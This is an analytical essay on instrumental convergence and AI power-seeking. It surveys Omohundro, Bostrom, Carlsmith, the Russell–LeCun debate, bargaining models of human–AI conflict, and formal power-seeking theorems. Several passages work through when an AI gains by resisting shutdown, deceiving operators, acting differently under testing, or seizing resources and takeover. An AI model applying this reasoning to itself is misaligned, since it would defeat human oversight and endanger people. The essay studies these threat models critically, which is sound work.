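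More energy, matter and computing power would help with almost any goal, including some that sound modest. An AI that wanted to make 32 paperclips could finish quickly and then keep checking that there were 32 and that each met the specification, because every check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. Bostrom says this happens only if the AI can get resources with almost no effort or sacrifice and has no better use for its time. Agents that can't expand easily, or that have rivals of similar power, may decide that expansion isn't worth it. The argument also assumes that the AI's goal doesn't count harm to others as a loss, which is why Omohundro's agents gather resources without caring whom they hurt.

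Operators might try to block all this with rules and barriers, but Omohundro expects a powerful AI to treat a barrier as one more problem to solve. If programmers gave it a revulsion against altering its own code, he suggests, it might build another program to do the altered computations. This suggestion is less convincing than the rest of his argument, because an AI that did not want to become a different kind of system would have no reason to look for a workaround. It would have a reason only if the revulsion were narrower than the programmers intended, though that is an easy mistake to make.

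All of these steps treat the AI as consistently pursuing a stable set of goals. Omohundro argues that powerful AIs would make themselves consistent, because inconsistency wastes resources. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep buying tickets and never be satisfied. Other agents could exploit this kind of inconsistency, so an AI that found it in itself would want to remove it. Bostrom is more cautious and notes that an agent which never meets anyone ready to exploit it loses little by being slightly inconsistent. An AI's goals might therefore remain inconsistent for a long time, which would make its behaviour harder to predict from them.

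### When resistance is worth the risk

An AI can have a reason to resist shutdown and still decide against it. Suppose it cares only about finishing a task, and there is a 10 per cent chance that its operators will switch it off first. If it complies, it has a 90 per cent chance of finishing. If it resists and succeeds, it is certain to finish, but if it resists and fails, the operators will end the task. It should therefore resist only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. A plan with an 80 per cent chance of working would lower its chance of finishing from 90 to 80 per cent.

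The threshold falls as shutdown becomes more likely.

| Chance of shutdown if the AI complies | Resistance pays if *q* is above |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.05 |

An AI that is nearly certain its operators will shut it down has almost nothing to lose, so even a plan with little chance of success may be worth trying. Such a system may be most dangerous to run after it learns that its operators have decided to replace it. Its decision also depends on its own estimate of *q*, which could be wrong. An overconfident AI might resist and fail, which would at least warn people.

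An AI's other values can change whether it resists. Suppose finishing the task is worth 100 points, and resisting would require the AI to deceive its operators, which it dislikes by 12 points. With a 10 per cent chance of shutdown, complying is worth 90 and resisting is worth only 88 even if it is certain to succeed, so this mild scruple is enough to prevent resistance. With a 50 per cent chance of shutdown, complying is worth 50, and the AI resists if *q* is above 0.62.

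The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has used similar considerations to examine the argument that a superintelligent AI would try to take over the world. In his framework, the AI must be able to make plans and carry them out, and must know enough to recognise a route to power. It must also care about results in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to be useful. An AI that has five minutes to fetch coffee gains nothing from conquering the world if that takes a week. If it meets these conditions, its choice depends on five further factors:

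- how well it expects to do without a takeover
- how much better it would do after a successful one
- how strongly it objects to what it would have to do along the way
- how likely it is to succeed
- how bad failure would be

Carlsmith's main point is that the classic argument, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky made it, depends heavily on takeover being easy. The shutdown calculation shows why. Suppose that a failed takeover would leave the AI with nothing. If an attempt is 99.9 per cent certain to work, it is worthwhile for any AI that expects to get less than 99.9 per cent as much peacefully as it would by taking over. Almost any unsatisfied wish is then reason enough to try, so we can predict what the AI will do without knowing much about its goals. If the chance is 50 per cent, an AI should try only if it expects to get less than half as much peacefully. The AI with 32 paperclips, which is already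 almost certain that it has succeeded, would be foolish to risk them.

The number of routes to power also matters. Suppose developers have trained an AI to be strongly averse to lying. If it could take over in a hundred ways, some would probably involve nothing it regards as a lie. If the only way is to deceive the staff of one data centre, the aversion may be enough to stop it, even if the developers instilled it rather crudely. Carlsmith thinks whether developers can shape an AI's motives well enough is an open empirical question.

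He does not conclude that the danger is small, because the classic argument will apply in full if developers build AIs that could easily take over in many ways. But less powerful AIs will probably come first, and people could use them to make later ones safer, so it matters in practice what those earlier AIs stand to gain by cooperating.

### A dangerous AI without a grievance

The argument predicts that a capable AI with an ordinary goal may resist shutdown and retraining, accumulate resources, and remove obstacles, including people who might interfere. *Instrumental Convergence*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that a superintelligent AI would prefer plans in which other agents make few of the important decisions. It would also have reason to prevent humans from building a second superintelligence, with which it might have to share the universe. To the people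 affected, this behavior would look much like a seizure of power.

A sand-counting AI that controlled the Philippines would have no use for monuments or loyal subjects, but it would keep people off the beach. If it needed human workers, it might pay them or force them, depending on which was more efficient. It would not ruin its former managers' careers over old orders unless doing so helped it count. Omohundro says that his chess robot would behave like a human sociopath obsessed with chess. The comparison is vivid but a little misleading, because a human sociopath may enjoy pushing people around.

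People could tell such an AI from a resentful one by changing its circumstances. An apology might calm the resentful AI but would not affect the sand-counter. A reliable promise that a copy would continue the count would satisfy the sand-counter, even if its makers then switched it off rudely, but the resentful AI might find the promise insulting.

An AI's statements are a less useful clue. The argument gives no reason to expect an AI to justify itself to the people it is about to remove. But while it still depended on them, it might claim that humans had enslaved it if that was likely to gain it sympathy or time. Such a complaint could therefore be sincere, tactical or, in a language model, copied from human writing.

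An AI's good behaviour can also be misleading. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants only to calculate decimals of pi and cooperates with humans because this currently gets it more decimals. If it came to expect more decimals from destroying humanity, its behaviour would change at once. Power would not have corrupted it, because its values would not have changed.

### Whether instrumental convergence is another projection

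Some critics think that this argument, too, reads human ambitions into machines. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker complained that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He attributes despots and serial killers to natural selection in one species of primate. He finds it telling that people who predict the future of technology seldom imagine AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone.

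Pinker's objection is a good one against the machine tyrant of fiction, and Yudkowsky made much the same one in 2001. It doesn't apply to the sand-counter, because that example doesn't assume a wish to dominate anyone. Pinker's main premise, that being smart is not the same as wanting something, amounts to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The disagreement is about what an intelligent system would do once it wanted something.

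Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), calls scenarios in which an AI pursues a badly chosen goal self-refuting. Humans would have to be clever enough to design an all-powerful AI but stupid enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The AI would have to be brilliant enough to rewire brains but too dim to understand what people had asked for. He says that balancing conflicting goals and interpreting what a speaker means are part of intelligence.

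But the AI could know what its makers meant and not care, just as a burglar knows that the homeowner wants to keep the silver.

Pinker's point about testing is stronger. Engineers develop technology gradually, and he notes that deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the early twentieth century. But those improvements relied on statistics about past accidents, each of which society could survive. An AI that understood its situation might also behave better when it recognised a test, which a car can't do.

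Pinker also observes that an AI would depend on people to build its processors, power supply and robots, so it would be helpless without their cooperation. This is a claim that *q* is low, and it does not rest on psychology. The argument weakens as people connect AI to more of the economy. Pinker was also reassured by the AI of 2019, which he called an idiot savant with little ability outside the problems it was set up to solve. That description does not fit today's general-purpose language models.

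#### The coffee robot

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They argue that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Humans associate intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped their ancestors win status. Other intelligent animals live differently. Orangutans are mostly solitary and the females don't seek dominance, while female elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. They add that AI never went through natural selection, so it had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

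The article started an argument online, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied with a toy example based on a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions and collects rewards. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is a small chance that a human will switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan includes pressing the button. If the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent, pressing the button raises the robot's chance of fetching the coffee from 99 to 100 per cent. Russell stressed that the robot needs no hatred, desire for power or built-in survival instinct to do this.

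Zador asked why switching off the human would be the robot's best plan. He argued that unless the robot was all-powerful, people might retaliate, or might already have built other robots to protect them. If it was all-powerful, it could put a force field around its off switch and leave the human alone. Russell answered that switching off the human was the best plan in the model as he had defined it. He added that he was trying to avoid, among other things, a robot nobody could ever switch off.

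Russell's example proves that an agent can have a reason to disable a human without any human-like motive, which refutes the claim that a machine would need a survival instinct. It does not show how often real agents would have such a reason. In his example, pressing the button has no penalty and always works, so *q* is 1. Zador was in effect saying that the real *q* would be lower. If the button failed more than 1 per cent of the time, and failure meant no coffee, the robot should not press it. The AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, says in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that nobody in the exchange realised they should have been debating how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that an AI learns to seek it. Mathematicians and computer scientists have since tried to answer part of this question with theorems.

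LeCun's replies to Russell were mostly about engineering. He said the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee. This is correct and a good argument for giving AIs short tasks with a clear end. But customers will also want AIs that manage a pension fund or a supply chain for years, and those have a reason to protect themselves for as long as the job lasts.

LeCun also thought that only unbelievably stupid people would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, or leave themselves no way to add new ones. When he mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, Russell said this proved his own point, because capable people had put the wrong goal into a very powerful system and noticed only afterwards. LeCun could fairly reply that they did notice and changed it, but Facebook's system had no plan to keep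 its old goal. A system that understood what its engineers were about to do, and had a reason to prevent it, would be a much harder test of his confidence.

If safeguards failed, LeCun expected people to attack the machine physically or use a second AI designed solely to defeat it. He said the specialised AI would always win if the two had similar computing power. This is far from obvious, because even an AI that excels at fighting other AIs must first find its target. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, understood Russell to be worried that the defending machines would carry weapons and might also have badly chosen goals.

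LeCun again used orangutans to argue that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones. If they weren't, he asked, why don't unsociable animals try to dominate? One answer is that an orangutan can't plan a conquest and would gain little fruit from one. A more worrying comparison is with the people who clear orangutans' forests to plant oil palms, since they do it for money and not from any urge to dominate orangutans.

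Bengio suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when human survival was at stake. If so, much of their disagreement was about acceptable risk, not about whether anyone was projecting human motives. Russell wanted researchers to stop building machines that pursue a fixed goal as though it were certainly right. A machine unsure of what people wanted would avoid interfering with things whose value it didn't know, and would have more reason to let people correct it.

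#### Borrowed persistence

Maarten Boudry makes a more precise charge of projection, about the word "goal". In his essay for Human Progress, he argues that people are used to the goals of evolved animals, which persist from one situation to the next and nearly all depend on staying alive. When people say that an AI has a goal, they assume the goal persists in the same way. A chess program tries to win, but only within a game, and it doesn't resist when someone unplugs it just before it delivers checkmate.

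This correctly identifies an assumption of the argument, but the example is limited. An ordinary chess engine evaluates only moves on the board and has no information about its plug, whereas Omohundro's robot has that information and has the goal of winning future games as well as the present one. Whether real AI systems will resemble the robot depends on what people build. An AI meant to run a laboratory for a year has to keep pursuing the same aims through interruptions and changes of plan, so its developers have a commercial reason to give it some of the persistence that Boudry associates with animals.

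Boudry's remedy is to give AIs only conditional goals with a time limit, such as optimising something only while they are running and subject to further instructions. But suppose an AI earns one point for each day it forecasts the weather, and only while it is running. If it were shut down with thirty days left, it would lose the chance to earn thirty points, so it has a reason to prevent a shutdown. For the remedy to work, the AI would have to value obeying further instructions more than earning points.

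He suggests adding a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the AI's reward to zero. This would work if the rule covered every kind of resistance and the AI could not interfere with it. But an AI might persuade its operators that the shutdown was their own bad idea, or become so useful that they never wanted to switch it off, and it is hard to say whether either counts as resistance. Developers of language models also can't write a goal directly into the system. They train the model on examples and feedback, and the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues that current methods could produce a wide variety of goals that researchers find hard to predict or shape.

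Boudry restated his view in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). He says natural selection is a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, while instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related. The 2025 supplement, however, holds that an AI with almost any goal would want to survive and gain resources, even if it had no survival instinct.

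The reasoning behind instrumental convergence works even for agents with no human feelings, so the charge of projection does not refute it. But Boudry is right that it requires an agent with goals about the future that guide its actions across many situations, and intelligence alone does not guarantee such goals. People who infer that an AI will want to survive just because it is very clever may well be relying on the instinct he describes, unlike those who first show that the particular AI has lasting goals and could gain by resisting.

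### Conflict as failed bargaining

People and an AI with different goals would not have to fight, even if both saw an advantage in winning. The political scientist James Fearon made the same argument about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so there is normally some agreement that both would prefer to fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides sometimes fail to reach one.

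Suppose humans and an AI both want the computers in a large data centre, which are worth 100 to each side. The AI would have a 40% chance of winning a fight. Whoever won, fighting would reduce the AI's payoff by 10 and the humans' by 15.

- The AI expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 from fighting.
- The humans expect 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 from fighting.

Any agreement that gives the AI more than 30 and less than 55 therefore leaves both sides better off than fighting. This bargaining range is 25 wide, equal to the damage that fighting would cause.

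The two sides may fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win. Perhaps the AI has found a flaw in the data centre's security and puts its chances of winning at 0.7, so it expects 60 from fighting. The humans don't know about the flaw and won't offer more than 55. The AI could convince them by revealing the flaw, but then they would repair it and the AI would lose its advantage. Both sides also have reason to bluff, so neither can simply believe the other's claims.

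A shift in power can cause a fight even when both sides know all the facts. Suppose they agree that the AI will get 45, but either side can reopen the agreement next year, when upgrades will have raised the AI's chance of winning to 0.9. The AI will then expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from fighting, so it will accept no less than that, leaving the humans with at most 20. If the humans mainly care about who controls the computers in the long run, they do better to fight now and expect 45. To prevent this, the AI would gladly promise not to use its future strength, but the humans couldn't rely on the promise because the AI would gain by breaking it next year.

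If developers were about to install much better monitoring, the AI would instead be the side that expected to become weaker and so had a reason to strike first. Fearon's third explanation, that some prizes can't be divided, probably matters less, because one side can usually compensate the other in another way.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this model to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He argues that both kinds of failure are especially likely between humans and AIs, because people find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or to understand how they reach decisions, and because AI capabilities could grow quickly and in jumps. His remedies include better measurement, which would reduce disagreement about who would win, and a cap on improvements in AI capabilities, which would slow the shift in power.

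On this account, a conflict could look like a revolt against masters or a pre-emptive strike by them, although neither side resented the other. Better feelings would not necessarily prevent it, since the humans in the example strike to avoid the bargain they expect next year. The model also assumes that both sides have something to lose. If an AI would win with probability 0.99 but lose 1 in the process, it expects 98 from fighting, so the humans can keep no more than 2 by negotiating. Bargaining theory gives some hope of peace with an AI roughly as powerful as its opponents, but very little hope of good terms with a far stronger one.

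### Rights as a safety measure

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein (2024) propose a way to keep the peace between humans and AIs of roughly human ability whose goals conflict with human goals. They argue that by default the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. Humans can switch off or retrain an AI whenever they like, so an AI has little to gain by being patient.

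Their solution is to give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, much as the law already does for companies. They think a right to protection from cruelty, like the one many countries give animals, would do little for human safety. Economic rights would let humans and AIs make many small trades, and over time both sides would gain more from trade than from a fight. Courts could also make human promises to an AI more believable, because the AI could sue if people broke them.

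The shutdown calculation shows how owning property might weaken an AI's reason to resist. An AI that expects its makers to delete it tomorrow, and that owns nothing, gets nothing by complying, so any chance of escape is worth taking. If it had earned money, it could pay somebody to continue its work after the deletion. If that gave it 60 per cent of what it wants, it would resist only if its chance of escape, *q*, were above 0.6. The same would be true of an AI that wanted to count sand, since it could hire people to do the counting, but not of an AI whose goal money could not advance.

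Someone who expects a slave revolt might favour the same rights, hoping that a fairly treated AI will have nothing to resent. In Salib and Goldstein's argument, the rights are meant to change what an AI gains by cooperating, so they would work even if the AI were incapable of gratitude.

Yudkowsky objected in 2001 to relying on reciprocity in this way. If programmers knew how to build an AI that would be friendly forever on condition that people treated it well while it was weak, he could not see why building an unconditionally friendly one would be any harder. The conditional version also adds risks, such as an AI ally that gives humanity 1 per cent of the galaxy and considers its obligation met.

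This is a good reason not to aim for a conditional friend when an unconditional one is available. But Salib and Goldstein address the case where developers have tried to build a well-meaning AI and failed. Their proposal requires only that the AI can see what it gains from trade, not that programmers instil lasting loyalty in it.

Yudkowsky warns that even his cheesecake-building AI would cooperate only with near-equals. Trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it does comparatively well. An AI might pay humans to do simple work so that it could concentrate on harder problems. But it could gain more by taking the resources humans live on. Suppose a worker's labour is worth 5 a year to the AI, while the land and electricity that support the worker would be worth 20. Trade is then better for the AI than leaving the worker alone, and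 taking the land and electricity is better still, unless the AI would lose too much by doing so.

Property rights could even bring that situation closer. An AI that could own things and sign contracts might lawfully buy computers, hire staff and become more powerful every year, which would give humans a reason to strike first. Legislators could limit what an AI may own or how fast it may expand, but each limit would also reduce what the AI gained by keeping the peace.

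## What the mathematical results on power-seeking prove

Russell's coffee robot had only one goal, so the example could not show how often seeking power would be the best policy. A theorem covering most possible goals would partly answer that question, and it would be a strong reply to the charge that people are projecting human motives onto AI. If staying switched on serves most goals simply because of which states an agent can reach from which others, the prediction doesn't depend on how anyone imagines the agent.

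Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove the claim in their title, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They cite LeCun and Zador's article for the suspicion that people worry about power-seeking because they think of AI as human. The paper traces the tendency to seek power to symmetries in the situations an agent faces.

### A robot with four places to end up

Their model is a Markov decision process, the kind Russell used. It has a finite set of *states*, the situations an agent can be in. In each state, the agent chooses an *action*, which takes it to another state. A *reward function* gives every state a number for how well it serves the agent's goal, and a *policy* specifies what the agent does in each state. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy collects more reward. The *discount rate*, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9,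 a reward one step later counts 90 per cent as much.

Turner and colleagues ask what optimal policies have in common across different reward functions. They treat shutdown as a state the agent can never leave.

Suppose a hospital robot has finished its shift. It can let the staff switch it off, or it can stay on and go into a hall. From the hall it must go to the ward, the kitchen or the laundry and stay there for good. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw the reward for each state independently and at random between 0 and 1. The robot maximizes its average reward over a very long time, so the moment it spends in the hall makes no difference.

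The robot will choose whichever of the four final states, being off or being in one of three places, has the highest reward. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so being off is best for a quarter of reward functions and staying on is best for the other three quarters, even though the robot has no urge to survive. With nine places to go instead of three, staying on would be best for 90 per cent of reward functions, and with 99 places, for 99 per cent.

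This depends on the robot giving weight to future rewards. If γ is 0, it compares only the reward for being off with the reward in the hall, and each is equally likely to be higher. For γ between 0 and 1, staying on is worth (1 − γ) times the reward in the hall plus γ times the best of the three rewards beyond it. The hall's reward averages 1/2 and the best of the three averages 3/4, so the chance that staying on is better is 0.5 + 0.25γ, or 72.5 per cent at γ = 0.9.

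Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average reward an agent could get from there if it acted optimally, taken over all the reward functions it might have:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\* is the total discounted reward from following the best policy from state *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

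In the example, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number between 0 and 1. The hall has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers. This is power *to* achieve goals, and the calculation does not include the hospital's patients and staff. A state's power also depends on which goals we consider possible. If we knew that the robot wanted only to be off, the off state would have the most power.

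### From the example to the theorem

The theorem does not need the strong assumption that rewards are drawn independently at random. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its numbers among the states. Suppose the four final states have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1. These numbers can be arranged in 24 ways. The off state gets the 4 in 6 of them, and one of the other states gets it in the remaining 18. The split is the same for any four different numbers.

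The general result concerns an agent choosing between two branches, where the larger branch leads to final states that match those on the smaller one except in name, plus others. If the agent maximises its average reward, at least as many arrangements of any reward function favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one. The theorem doesn't establish how many more arrangements favour the larger branch. Turner and colleagues leave open whether an environment with a million such symmetries would produce a stronger tendency than one with a single symmetry.

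"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" applies its result to Pac-Man. A player who runs into a ghost enters a "game over" state permanently, while one who stays alive can still reach thousands of other states. Most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score, therefore favour staying alive for now.

Optimal agents do not always go to the state with more power, though. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample, which a robot in a simple building can illustrate with the same numbers. The robot can go straight to a corridor with two rooms, or north to a lobby, where it can stay for good or walk on to the corridor. The lobby has more power than the corridor, 3/4 against 2/3, because it gives access to three final places instead of two. But the robot goes there only if the lobby has the highest reward of the three, which is true for a third of reward functions. Otherwise it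 goes straight to the corridor, since the lobby would only delay it.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2016) had earlier studied resources more directly. In their model, an agent divides its resources among separate regions at each step, and that division determines what it will have at the next step. Suppose the agent cares about only one region, and a neighbouring region contains 10 units of material that takes 2 units to extract. Stripping the neighbouring region leaves the agent 8 units better off, whether or not it is hostile to the inhabitants. An agent that valued the undisturbed region at more than 8 units would leave it alone.

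In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney objects that both models make substantial assumptions about the agent's goals or surroundings. A theorem about one kind of situation gives only limited support to Bostrom's much broader claim.

### What randomly chosen desires lead to

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow studies Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are picked at random. He assumes that no outcome is more likely to please her than any other, and that knowing how she feels about some outcomes reveals nothing about the rest. Under these assumptions, if Sia makes a single choice between any two options, she is equally likely to prefer either. For example, she has a 50% chance of choosing to be switched off over one particular alternative. The hospital robot tends to stay on only because staying on gives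 it a further choice.

Gallow finds that an agent with random desires, whom he calls Sia, is more likely to make some choices than others. She tends to favour options that give her more choices later. In one of his examples, she is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when she takes one. She will probably wait on the first day, because there is only one prize to take now and many to wait for.

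She also tends to keep her current desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between A and B, or adopt new desires that will certainly make her choose A. There are three possible outcomes: she keeps her desires and gets A, keeps them and gets B, or changes them and gets A. If the values of these outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, there is a two-thirds chance that the best one involves keeping her desires. This supports Bostrom's claim that an AI would resist changes to its goals, at least in simple cases like this.

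The third bias is towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose the values Sia places on outcomes are normally distributed, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The value of an option with a certain outcome also has a standard deviation of 10. The expected value of a coin toss between two outcomes is the average of their values, so its standard deviation is only about 7. An option with a certain outcome is therefore more likely than a coin toss to be the best of several options, and also more likely to be the worst. This bias has no clear connection with survival or resources. It even counts slightly against Sia making herself more intelligent, if she can't foresee what she would do afterwards.

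Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. To show that wanting more choices is different from wanting to survive, he imagines Sia, an agent with random desires, choosing between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives the round, she faces the same choice again. Many plans begin with a round of roulette and only one begins with the safe option, so she is likely to play.

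This proves that a bias towards having choices need not be a bias towards staying alive, but the example works only because the safe option ends the game. Dying normally removes more choices than it creates, so a bias towards having choices would often favour staying alive. That bias may be weak, however. As Gallow points out, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still very unlikely to say 500,000,000.

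### Goals that come from training

Developers do not pick an AI's goals at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this makes counting reward functions a poor guide to what real systems will do. An agent acts on the values it has, so how it would act if those values were shuffled is irrelevant.

Thorstad's example is meeting an old lady who needs to cross the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. As with the robot's rewards, there are 24 ways to arrange these numbers, and 18 of them make one of the crimes the best option. This does not mean that Thorstad had a 75 per cent chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing strongly favoured some arrangements over others. Thinking of more crimes he could commit does not make him more likely to commit one either.

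Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They say that one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking only in the absence of other information, and they grant that designers usually try to specify a good one. The remaining question is what happens when designers try and partly fail.

Thorstad discusses an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. The goal it learned was mistaken but far from a random draw, because collecting keys had been part of the task. He expects such mistakes to become rarer as developers train more capable systems on a wider range of material. He also asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and to say whether it would give everyone tumours to speed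 up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about its goals, since a model can answer a hypothetical question correctly without acting on that answer.

Suppose training has fixed the value the hospital robot places on being off at 0.8, but the ward, the kitchen and the laundry are new to it, and the values it places on them are still random. The chance that all three are worth less than 0.8 is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent, so the robot stays on 49 per cent of the time. If training had raised the value of being off to 0.95, it would stay on only 14 per cent of the time. With 99 new places instead of three, it would stay on more than 99 per cent of the time even if being off were worth 0.95.

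Someone who thinks an AI's reactions to new opportunities are like random draws should worry more as its opportunities multiply. Thorstad thinks an AI that has learned why some actions are wrong will recognise the same wrong in new forms, so extra opportunities matter much less. The disagreement is about how well training generalises, which counting reward functions cannot settle. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued in 2023 that power-seeking can be probable in trained agents too. Thorstad lists their result among the theorems that build on Turner's model, and thinks many of his objections should also apply to such extensions.

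#### Whether the states are worth counting

In a further objection, about the states themselves, Thorstad imagines replacing the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each of them it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the hospital robot could choose between Dreamland, with 97 final states, and the three places beyond the hall, 97 per cent of reward functions would favour Dreamland.

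If this result is believable, developers can easily make an AI harmless by telling it about Dreamland. If it isn't, that is probably because an intelligent agent would regard 97 ways of counting sheep as much the same. But then we can't assume that it would see important differences between the ward, the kitchen and the laundry either. The proportion of goals that favour staying on depends on how finely we divide up the world, and the model provides no correct way to divide it.

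I think that is a serious problem for anyone who uses the proportion as a forecast.

It weakens the informal argument less, because that argument starts from a particular goal and doesn't rely on counting. Dreamland would not help much in practice either, because a program that counts sheep still runs on a computer that people can switch off, which would give it a reason to stop them.

#### Optimal agents and agents that learn

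The theorem is also about optimal policies, which trained systems rarely find. Turner and colleagues point out that their definition of power can give odd results for this reason. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They also describe a fork where one branch leads to two final states that the agent can easily find. The other branch leads to three, but the agent can reach two of those only by taking one of two actions out of an astronomical number. The second branch gives the agent more power by the formal definition. But an agent that learns by trial and error would almost never discover those two actions, so in practice it can do more on the first branch.

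They therefore offer another measure, based on the best policy the agent knows. On this measure, an agent can gain power by learning as well as by moving to a better position. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the theorems in 2022 to a broader class of decision-makers. So the theorems don't require perfect optimisation, but they do require some assumption about how the agent turns its goals into actions.

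### From keeping options open to disempowering people

Even an AI that avoids shutdown might do people no harm. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that agents will actually pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. The first claim doesn't imply the second. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Nor does the second imply the third, since very few people who want a pay rise want to rule the world.

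The theorem supports, at most, the claim that agents seek power in the sense of keeping their options open. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents who care enough about the future would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. They also say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

One agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them proposed. Each has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Power becomes a contest when people want different things and will not give way. Gallow adds that removing humans might even leave an AI with fewer choices, because other agents keep presenting it with new decisions.

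These examples show that harm doesn't follow from the mathematics alone. They are less reassuring about an AI that needs land and electricity, since people need both and would not give them up easily. Whether the AI took them would depend on what it wanted them for and how much it cared about the people using them.

### When more power is a useful prediction

Tarsney tries to keep what is right in the claim by generalising it. His agents face a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes, and they maximise expected utility. He assumes that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no set of preferences is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He measures an agent's power by the *lotteries* (sets of probabilities for the outcomes) it can bring about.

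If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get there. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a destroyed agent can bring about only one lottery, and it could normally have brought about the same one by surviving and doing nothing.

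Tarsney's result seems to contradict Gallow's finding that there is no general bias towards survival, but the two differ in what they let an agent care about. Tarsney treats being destroyed and staying idle as leading to the same outcomes. Gallow lets the agent, Sia, care about which choice she made as well as its outcome, so the two options are never quite the same to her, and she may prefer to be destroyed. Survival is useful to an agent that cares only about results in the outside world, which is the type of agent Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind.

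Real choices usually involve giving something up, so one option rarely includes everything another offers. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all positions and still predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose. His proof compares two kinds of control. With four possible outcomes, it works like this:

- *Veto.* The agent rules out one outcome, and the other three each have a probability of 1/3.
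- *Boost.* The agent raises one outcome to a probability of 1/2, and the other three each have a probability of 1/6.

| Agent's goal | Value of the veto | Value of the boost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent chooses the veto, and the other chooses the boost. Unless we know the agent's type, we can't rank the options by power in a way that predicts its choice. Tarsney concludes that the claim contains some truth but may have limited use for prediction.

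He finds the claim more useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. That power includes both the veto and the boost, so an easily pleased agent and a demanding one would both want it. The exceptions are agents that already expect to do very well without it, or that would lose too much by seeking it. The claim is much less useful for prediction in a world of many strong competitors, where a bid for power is dangerous and closes off other possibilities. This agrees with Carlsmith's view that the classic argument depends on takeover being easy.

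Tarsney leaves open how hard it will be to give real AIs good goals, and he does not argue that their goals will be random. He notes that the precise odds may matter little in deciding whether to worry, since even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be alarming.

### How much psychology remains

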